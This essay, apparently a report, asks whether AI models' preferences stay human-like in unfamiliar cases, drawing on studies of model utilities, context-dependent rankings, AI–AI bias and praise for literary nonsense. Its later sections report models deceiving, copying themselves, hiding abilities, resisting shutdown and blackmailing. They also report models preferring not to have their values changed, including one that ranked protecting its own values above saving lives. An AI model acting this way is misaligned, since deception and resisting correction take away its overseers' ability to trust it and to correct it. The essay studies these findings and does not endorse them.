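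Developers may have reasons to prefer agents with rules. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if an AI had the right values, developers wouldn't trust it to calculate the best action, just as employers don't give subordinates unlimited discretion. They would also want to limit what it can do, so that a fault can't destroy all their data. The post concedes that these reasons become weaker as AI gets closer to superintelligence.

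In a follow-up essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith qualifies his own reply. He argues that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that an AI will actually put on it, and that most catastrophic actions are easy to recognise as wrong, but that manipulation is an exception. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much harder to say when emotional rhetoric is manipulative. An AI that can predict how a person will respond to every possible wording can't settle a doubtful case by asking them, because it knows that one wording will get a yes and another will get a no.

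For concepts like manipulation, Carlsmith accepts that an AI may need to be much closer to us, both in how it understands the concept and in how it extends it to new cases. He considers this problem urgent because people will be relying on advanced AI for advice long before anyone has solved it. The film has a mild version of the same problem, since a user who has just watched something so flattering may sincerely report that it helped.

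### Disagreement between people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith develops the idea that if slightly different values are so dangerous, we should also be afraid of each other. Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future include endless repetition of one perfect experience, and people living inside machines that simulate a good life. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with either. If those friends had complete control of the future, they might, by Yudkowsky's standard, ruin it as thoroughly as a paperclip maximizer would.

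He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander says that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious system would have us sing hymns forever inside a giant cube of semiprecious stone.

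Carlsmith follows the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If any difference in values is fatal, people can trust nobody but themselves, and they can't even trust who they will be next week, since a book or indigestion might have changed their values slightly by then. A commenter on the essay points out that population growth also fills the world with agents whose values differ slightly from ours, yet hardly anyone thinks it is bad for that reason. The commenter concludes that if the argument against AI also condemns population growth, the argument is flawed.

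There are objections to this. People have similar brains and upbringings, and Carlsmith acknowledges that AIs are much less like us than we are like each other. People might also come to agree if they thought for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. And no person has ever had the power to rearrange the whole world. We can live with people whose values differ from ours partly because laws, rivals and shortages limit everyone's options. A very capable AI might escape those limits.

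Suppose a second person ranks answers by 0.9*h* + 0.1*p*. The two people agree on all the familiar answers. They also agree that answer E is better than both the first film, which scores only 1.9 for the second person, and the film with *p* = 30, which scores 3.9. They disagree only when *p* rises above 41, whereas the model, with its equal weights, disagreed with the first person when *p* rose above 9. Small differences in values do eventually lead to different choices, but the smaller the difference, the more extreme the options have to be.

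The comparison with people therefore refutes the claim that every error is fatal. But an AI's errors may still be larger than the differences between people, and the AI may have more extreme options than any person has had.

People also disagree with each other, so premise 4 only requires a model's choices to fall within the range of human choices. Some people would rather watch a delightful film about themselves than read criticism of their business plan. If enough of them weigh pleasantness as the model does, its choice is human-like by this standard, even though the user still has a bad plan.

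### Training on the new options

Suppose developers notice the film and add it to the five training answers with its correct score of 1. The model's score for the film is 1 + 9*b*, so *b* has to be zero, and this one new answer corrects both weights. To separate *n* features that always went together in training, developers need *n* − 1 suitably different new answers.

Much depends on the accuracy of the score. If a rater likes the film enough to give it 1.9, *b* becomes 0.1, and the model will again prefer a useless answer once *p* rises above 41. A reader of Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* asked what happens if somebody rewards the bad behaviour on purpose. A company that earns money from the time users spend with its product might give the film a 10, which would raise *b* to 1, and helpfulness would then no longer affect the model's choice.

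As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares think developers won't be able to train an advanced AI on tasks much like the ones that matter, because those tasks take too long or are too hard for people to judge. He thinks the gap between the training tasks and the ones that matter could be smaller than they assume. Developers could try to make an AI more capable only where it can't do serious harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it more options. In the talk, he compares this to working with a simulated human brain. We would want to know the person well before giving him an important job, and we wouldn't want to give him an untested intelligence-enhancing drug on his first day.

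Training could also continue while the AI works. Developers could check a random sample of its real tasks and correct its mistakes, with the AI unable to tell which tasks are in the sample. Dangerous situations would then no longer lie outside the training distribution, because any of them might be a training case. People would probably need other AI systems to help judge the harder tasks. A commenter on the follow-up essay warns that human judgements may not be a safe guide once an AI far more capable than people is optimising for them. A rater who has just watched the film is a mild example of this problem.

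A questioner at the talk described a less favourable scenario, in which a company has just invented a new kind of AI that works differently from its current models, a rival has stolen the current one, and managers want a million copies of the new system running the research within two months. Carlsmith agreed that this would be frightening. He normally imagines a future that may also arrive fast, but through roughly the methods developers use now. He said that a change to a fundamentally different kind of system would be a good reason to doubt that earlier safety work still applied.

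Even under better conditions, developers can add the film to the training data only after a person or the model has thought of it. By then some users may already have watched it and kept their bad plans. Most mistakes of this kind are minor enough to learn from. But if a new option would let the model avoid further correction, developers have to get the model's choice right the first time, because they may not be able to retrain it afterwards.

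## What models have chosen outside familiar cases

Researchers can't test a model on an option that hasn't been invented yet, but they can ask it about choices that people seldom face, such as how many lives in one country are worth one life in another. They can also give it material that barely existed when people wrote most of the training text, such as writing by other models. According to premise 4, models should still choose roughly as people would in these cases.

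A model that doesn't choose as people would may have made an error, such as misreading a sentence, in which case pointing out the error should change its choice. It may have the same concepts as people but weigh them differently, like the assistant that knew the film was unhelpful and preferred it anyway. Or it may be using an alien concept, which sorts cases in a way that people can't follow. The film example shows that weighing shared concepts differently can be just as harmful as using an alien one, although talk of alien drives suggests the latter.

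### Putting preferences on a scale

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 language models using a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

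They then fitted a utility scale to the answers. The method assumes that the value a model puts on an outcome varies a little from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that curing a disease has μ = 2 and σ = 0.6, planting a forest has μ = 1 and σ = 0.8, and getting a parrot has μ = 0 and σ = 0.6. (These figures are invented.) For the cure against the forest, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the cure 84 percent of the time. It should also choose the forest over the parrot 84 percent of the time. The scale then predicts the remaining comparison, in which the cure should beat the parrot 99 percent of the time. If the model actually chose the parrot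 half the time, no scale of this sort would describe it well.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the scale fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of triplets, but the largest models produced one in under 1 percent. These models tended to value a gamble at about the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named their highest-rated option more than 60 percent of the time.

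This is good evidence that the larger models have preferences in the sense used here, at least when they answer this kind of question. It doesn't show that the preferences are anchored to ours, since a paperclip maximizer's preferences could also be perfectly coherent. Some of the models' preferences do look human, however. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to five years later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, meaning that a delay reduced the value of money quickly at first and then more slowly. Larger models also showed a stronger preference against having their values changed, as many people would.

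Larger models also had more similar preference scales. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were pretrained on much the same text. That would support the view that pretraining anchors AI preferences to human concepts, but models from different companies also go through similar post-training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

### Trading lives

The most widely discussed result concerns how models value different people's lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues asked about various numbers of lives and fitted the curve

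*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives and *a* and *b* are constants for that country. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. When asked directly, the same model may deny having such preferences. It also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people.

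A ratio of ten to one sounds like a very strong preference, but it could describe a weak one. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

exp[(*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵤ) / *a*],

where *b*ⱼ is Japan's constant and *b*ᵤ is America's. Suppose a model cares a lot about the number of lives, so *a* is 1, and every σ is 0.5. For the ratio to be ten, the two constants must differ by 2.3, and the model will choose a Japanese life over an American one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Now suppose the model hardly responds to numbers, so *a* is only 0.1. A difference of 0.23 is then enough for the same ratio, and the model will choose the Japanese life just 63 percent of the time. In the second case, the more troubling fact about the model is that it is almost as happy to save one person as ten.

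In either case, nothing suggests that GPT-4o has a strange concept of a life or of Japan. It has weighed familiar things in a way that few people would defend. It is harder to say whether this weighting is outside the human range, because people don't value all lives equally in practice either, and they often respond weakly to large numbers. The best comparison would be with people answering the same forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' political preferences with those of American politicians, but they used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate the politicians' answers.

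### The same choice in a Reddit post

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences stay the same when the model is doing another task. They asked five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between every pair of outcomes from a list of 50. Sometimes they asked directly, and sometimes the model had to choose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The researchers didn't give the model a persona.

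The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two. In every setting, models tended to rank saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. Rankings changed much more within these broad groups. About 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Outcomes involving animals, human life and the model's own future were among the least stable, while world events such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease were the most stable.

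Easy comparisons, such as a cure for Alzheimer's against nuclear war, can keep the overall correlation high even when rankings disagree on difficult ones. Qwen3-30B's overall ranking was stable, but its rankings of the outcomes about human life had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two settings that differed most.

Trhlik and colleagues also compared the size of the utilities. They set "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair, the largest ratio in the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The monetary value of a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Some of this spread would appear by chance because the method compares the highest and lowest of five estimates. The typical difference between two settings was smaller, a factor of 1.55. These ratios are also calculated differently from the ten-to-one figure for American and Japanese lives,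 so we can't use them to estimate how much that figure would change.

When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. A safety test that asked the question only on its own would have missed this ranking.

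Rewording could not easily explain differences of this size. In a related experiment, the researchers asked models questions such as which of two countries was more democratic or had better "vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the answers in 37 percent of comparisons, versus 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the randomness of the output. The bare question was not a neutral baseline, because all five models ranked the countries of the Global North (broadly, the richer ones) higher in response to it than they did on average across the settings.

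Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least. With only five models, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it complicates the finding that larger models are more coherent. A model can have very consistent preferences within one kind of task and different ones in another, perhaps because it is better at working out what each task calls for.

These results partly support the optimist, because the models preferred saving lives to saving money in every setting, and that is an important human preference. But if the way a model trades some lives against others depends on whether it is writing an essay or a Reddit post, that pattern is closer to a habit than a preference by the definition used here. Premise 4 says that *the model* will choose as people would, which assumes that it has one set of preferences to extend to new cases.

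Trhlik and colleagues don't distinguish between two explanations for the changes. The model's preferences may change with the task, as they might if different settings gave weight to different characters. Or the model may only be writing what it predicts the reader of a school essay expects. Researchers could test this by giving the model's choices consequences, for example by having it write a school essay about two charities and then, as a separate step, divide a real budget between them. If the essay task changed what the model argued but not how it divided the money, its preferences would be steadier than the experiment suggests.

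### Prose by people and prose by models

Text written by language models was rare when people wrote most of what the models learned from, but it is now common. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested how models judge it. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write alternatives. For each product, the models received the title and a plain list of features, but not the original description. The same five models then read both versions and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy.

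The researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose between the versions without knowing who wrote them. The table shows how often people and models chose the item a model had described.

| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
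| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People and models both tended to prefer the papers and films that GPT-4 had described, and models did so more strongly. With products, people usually preferred the one a person had described, while models strongly preferred the one GPT-4 had described. Both descriptions were of the same product, so no single choice was an error, but the consistent difference between models and people needs explaining.

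The human comparison is weak, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge, because only six people judged each type of item. But a difference of 53 percentage points is too large to dismiss easily. The models' tendency to favour one position in the list may even hide part of their preference for model-written text. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it will choose the model-written text 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 percent of the time, which greatly understates its preference.

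One possible explanation is that each model recognises and favours its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in the data that Laurito and colleagues had published. Because the same five models wrote and chose, the share of trials in which model *j* picked a text by model *i* can be written as

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ measures how attractive *i*'s writing is to every model, *b*ⱼ measures how much *j* likes model-written text in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The term γ applies only when a model is judging its own writing. For products, models chose their own text in 78.8 percent of trials and other models' text in 77.5 percent, so γ was 1.3 percentage points. Over all three types of item, it was 1.9 points.

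Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain such a small advantage by reassigning which writer counted as each chooser's own model. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 gave an advantage at least as large as the real one. The data can't rule out a preference of up to about four points for a model's own writing, but this would be much smaller than the general preference for model-written text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should weigh the analysis with that in mind. The result applies only to these five models, all released in 2024 or earlier.

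Models may behave differently in hiring. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that a model screening job applicants may systematically prefer résumés it wrote itself. Other recent results are mixed. In a 2026 study cited by Żatuchin, Yang and colleagues had 20 models judge pairs of equally good answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, and nine favoured the other answer. A model's preference for its own writing therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

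Żatuchin also cites a possible cause of the shared taste. Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it rises with the average penalty, −log *p*, that the text would have received in pretraining. In human writing, predictable text is often competent text, because muddled sentences and misused words are surprising. If models have learned to treat predictability as a sign of quality, they will tend to overrate text that is more predictable than what people write. Model-written prose would then be much like sucralose, because it would satisfy a liking that formed around good human writing without having to be better.

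That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the product descriptions. A simpler possibility is that models and people both value clarity and completeness, but models give them more weight. Neither explanation requires the models to have an alien concept. They seem to share a recognisable idea of a good description but weigh its qualities differently from people, much as the assistant did when it ranked the film.

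### Praise for nonsense

Predictability can't fully explain models' preferences, because models also praise some very surprising text. Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich began testing this in 2025. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports his follow-up study, which covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and has not yet been peer reviewed.

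Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten. He repeated the tests many times, and the models consistently rated nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. One highly rated passage included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

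This looks like a proxy in the same sense as sweetness. Bodily images, dark atmosphere and unusual words often appear in admired modern fiction, so a model that rewards them can often identify good writing. Writers who want to be understood limit how many they use. Heilig's method removes this limit, as the video tools did in the film example, and the features then reach an extreme where they no longer accompany good writing.

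The ratings alone don't show whether this is an error or a difference in how much weight the model gives to meaning. A researcher could ask the model what happens in the passage. If it describes a plot that isn't there, and repeats it when questioned, it has misread the text. If it answers that the passage means nothing but still rates it a nine, it gives meaning less weight than most readers do. If models from different companies agreed on which nonsense was best, and people could find no pattern in the choices even after studying them, that would be some evidence for an alien concept. The study would have to give people a fair chance to find the pattern, since the grandmasters who learned some of AlphaZero's ideas show that people can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept.

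Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the research, doubts that people are very different from the models. All forms of intelligence have blind spots, he says, and readers have praised obscure writing because it sounded profound. His objection would be stronger if a group of people had rated the same passages. It also doesn't remove the practical problem, because the effect wasn't limited to literary taste. When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, the models sometimes rated the argument higher and sometimes lower. Shevlin agrees that this leaves processes with little human oversight open to exploitation, such as journals' use of models to review academic submissions.

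Companies also use models to judge other models' work during training. Heilig warns that a taste like this could pass from one version to the next. If a model judge rewards dense, ominous prose, reinforcement learning will strengthen that style, and the next model may judge by similar standards. People would notice the results in fiction, but they might miss a similar effect in text they seldom read, such as long technical reports.

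The fix may also have been narrow. After Heilig published his first experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that somebody at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, the training taught the model about those phrases without correcting how it rates nonsense in general, since later versions still rated new nonsense highly. In the film example, one accurately scored new answer corrected both weights, but only because the model could not memorise that answer as a special case, which a large network can easily do.

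### When two copies of Claude talk

Models also face an unusual situation when nobody gives them a task. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, describes open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude. The copies usually began to discuss consciousness and their own existence, and many conversations then moved on to gratitude, unity and spiritual themes. Some ended with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

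These themes are all common in human writing, so the concepts are familiar, but the conversations reached them with odd regularity. A small tendency could explain this if each copy matches the other's warmth and adds a little more. If every message were 10 percent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about sixteen times as effusive as the first (1.1²⁹). A human speaker usually interrupts this by changing the subject or asking a practical question. The models therefore seem to have a human preference that is slightly too strong and that nothing in the conversation limits. It was harmless here, but it shows how a preference that is barely visible in one answer can determine the outcome of a long process.

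### Misbehaviour with recognisable goals

The cases so far involve odd tastes more than dangerous aims. Carlsmith's November 2025 essay on human-like motivations considers the more serious incidents, in which models deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hid their abilities or resisted shutdown. He observes that they mostly did so for reasons people can recognise. Some models were trying to be helpful or to prevent harm, or were pursuing a goal given in the prompt. Others had switched to a familiar kind of character or were trying to finish their task. Some may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model acting against its developers in pursuit of a truly strange goal, though he added that this "could change fast".

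The 2026 experiments on emotion vectors, midtraining and stories mostly fit the pattern. They involved blackmail, cheating and harmful advice to rude users, which all have obvious human counterparts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes put protecting an AI's values above saving a life, and many fictional characters would similarly rather die than be brainwashed.

However, researchers tend to test for misbehaviour they can imagine, and a test for blackmail won't detect other kinds. Carlsmith warns that searches inside a network are also subject to "serious selection effects". He got a creepy impression of a "strange, alien mind" from some of the written reasoning in a study of scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, though he thinks how to interpret that reasoning is an open question.

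Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI often count the bad incidents as evidence but not the much larger number of times a model behaved well in a somewhat new situation. He is right that both should count. Developers have trained models on a limited set of conversations, and the models have also behaved fairly well on requests that nobody planned for. Someone who thought the models' motives were very alien would not have expected this.

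How much this tells us about premise 4, though, depends on how new those situations were. Most unplanned requests combine familiar features, and even the worst incidents mostly involved options that appear in human stories, such as lying, escaping and blackmail. We may also recognise the goal behind such an act without knowing it precisely enough to predict choices in new situations. "Hunger" would have been a recognisable explanation of why our ancestors ate honeycomb, but no one could have predicted the demand for sucralose from it.
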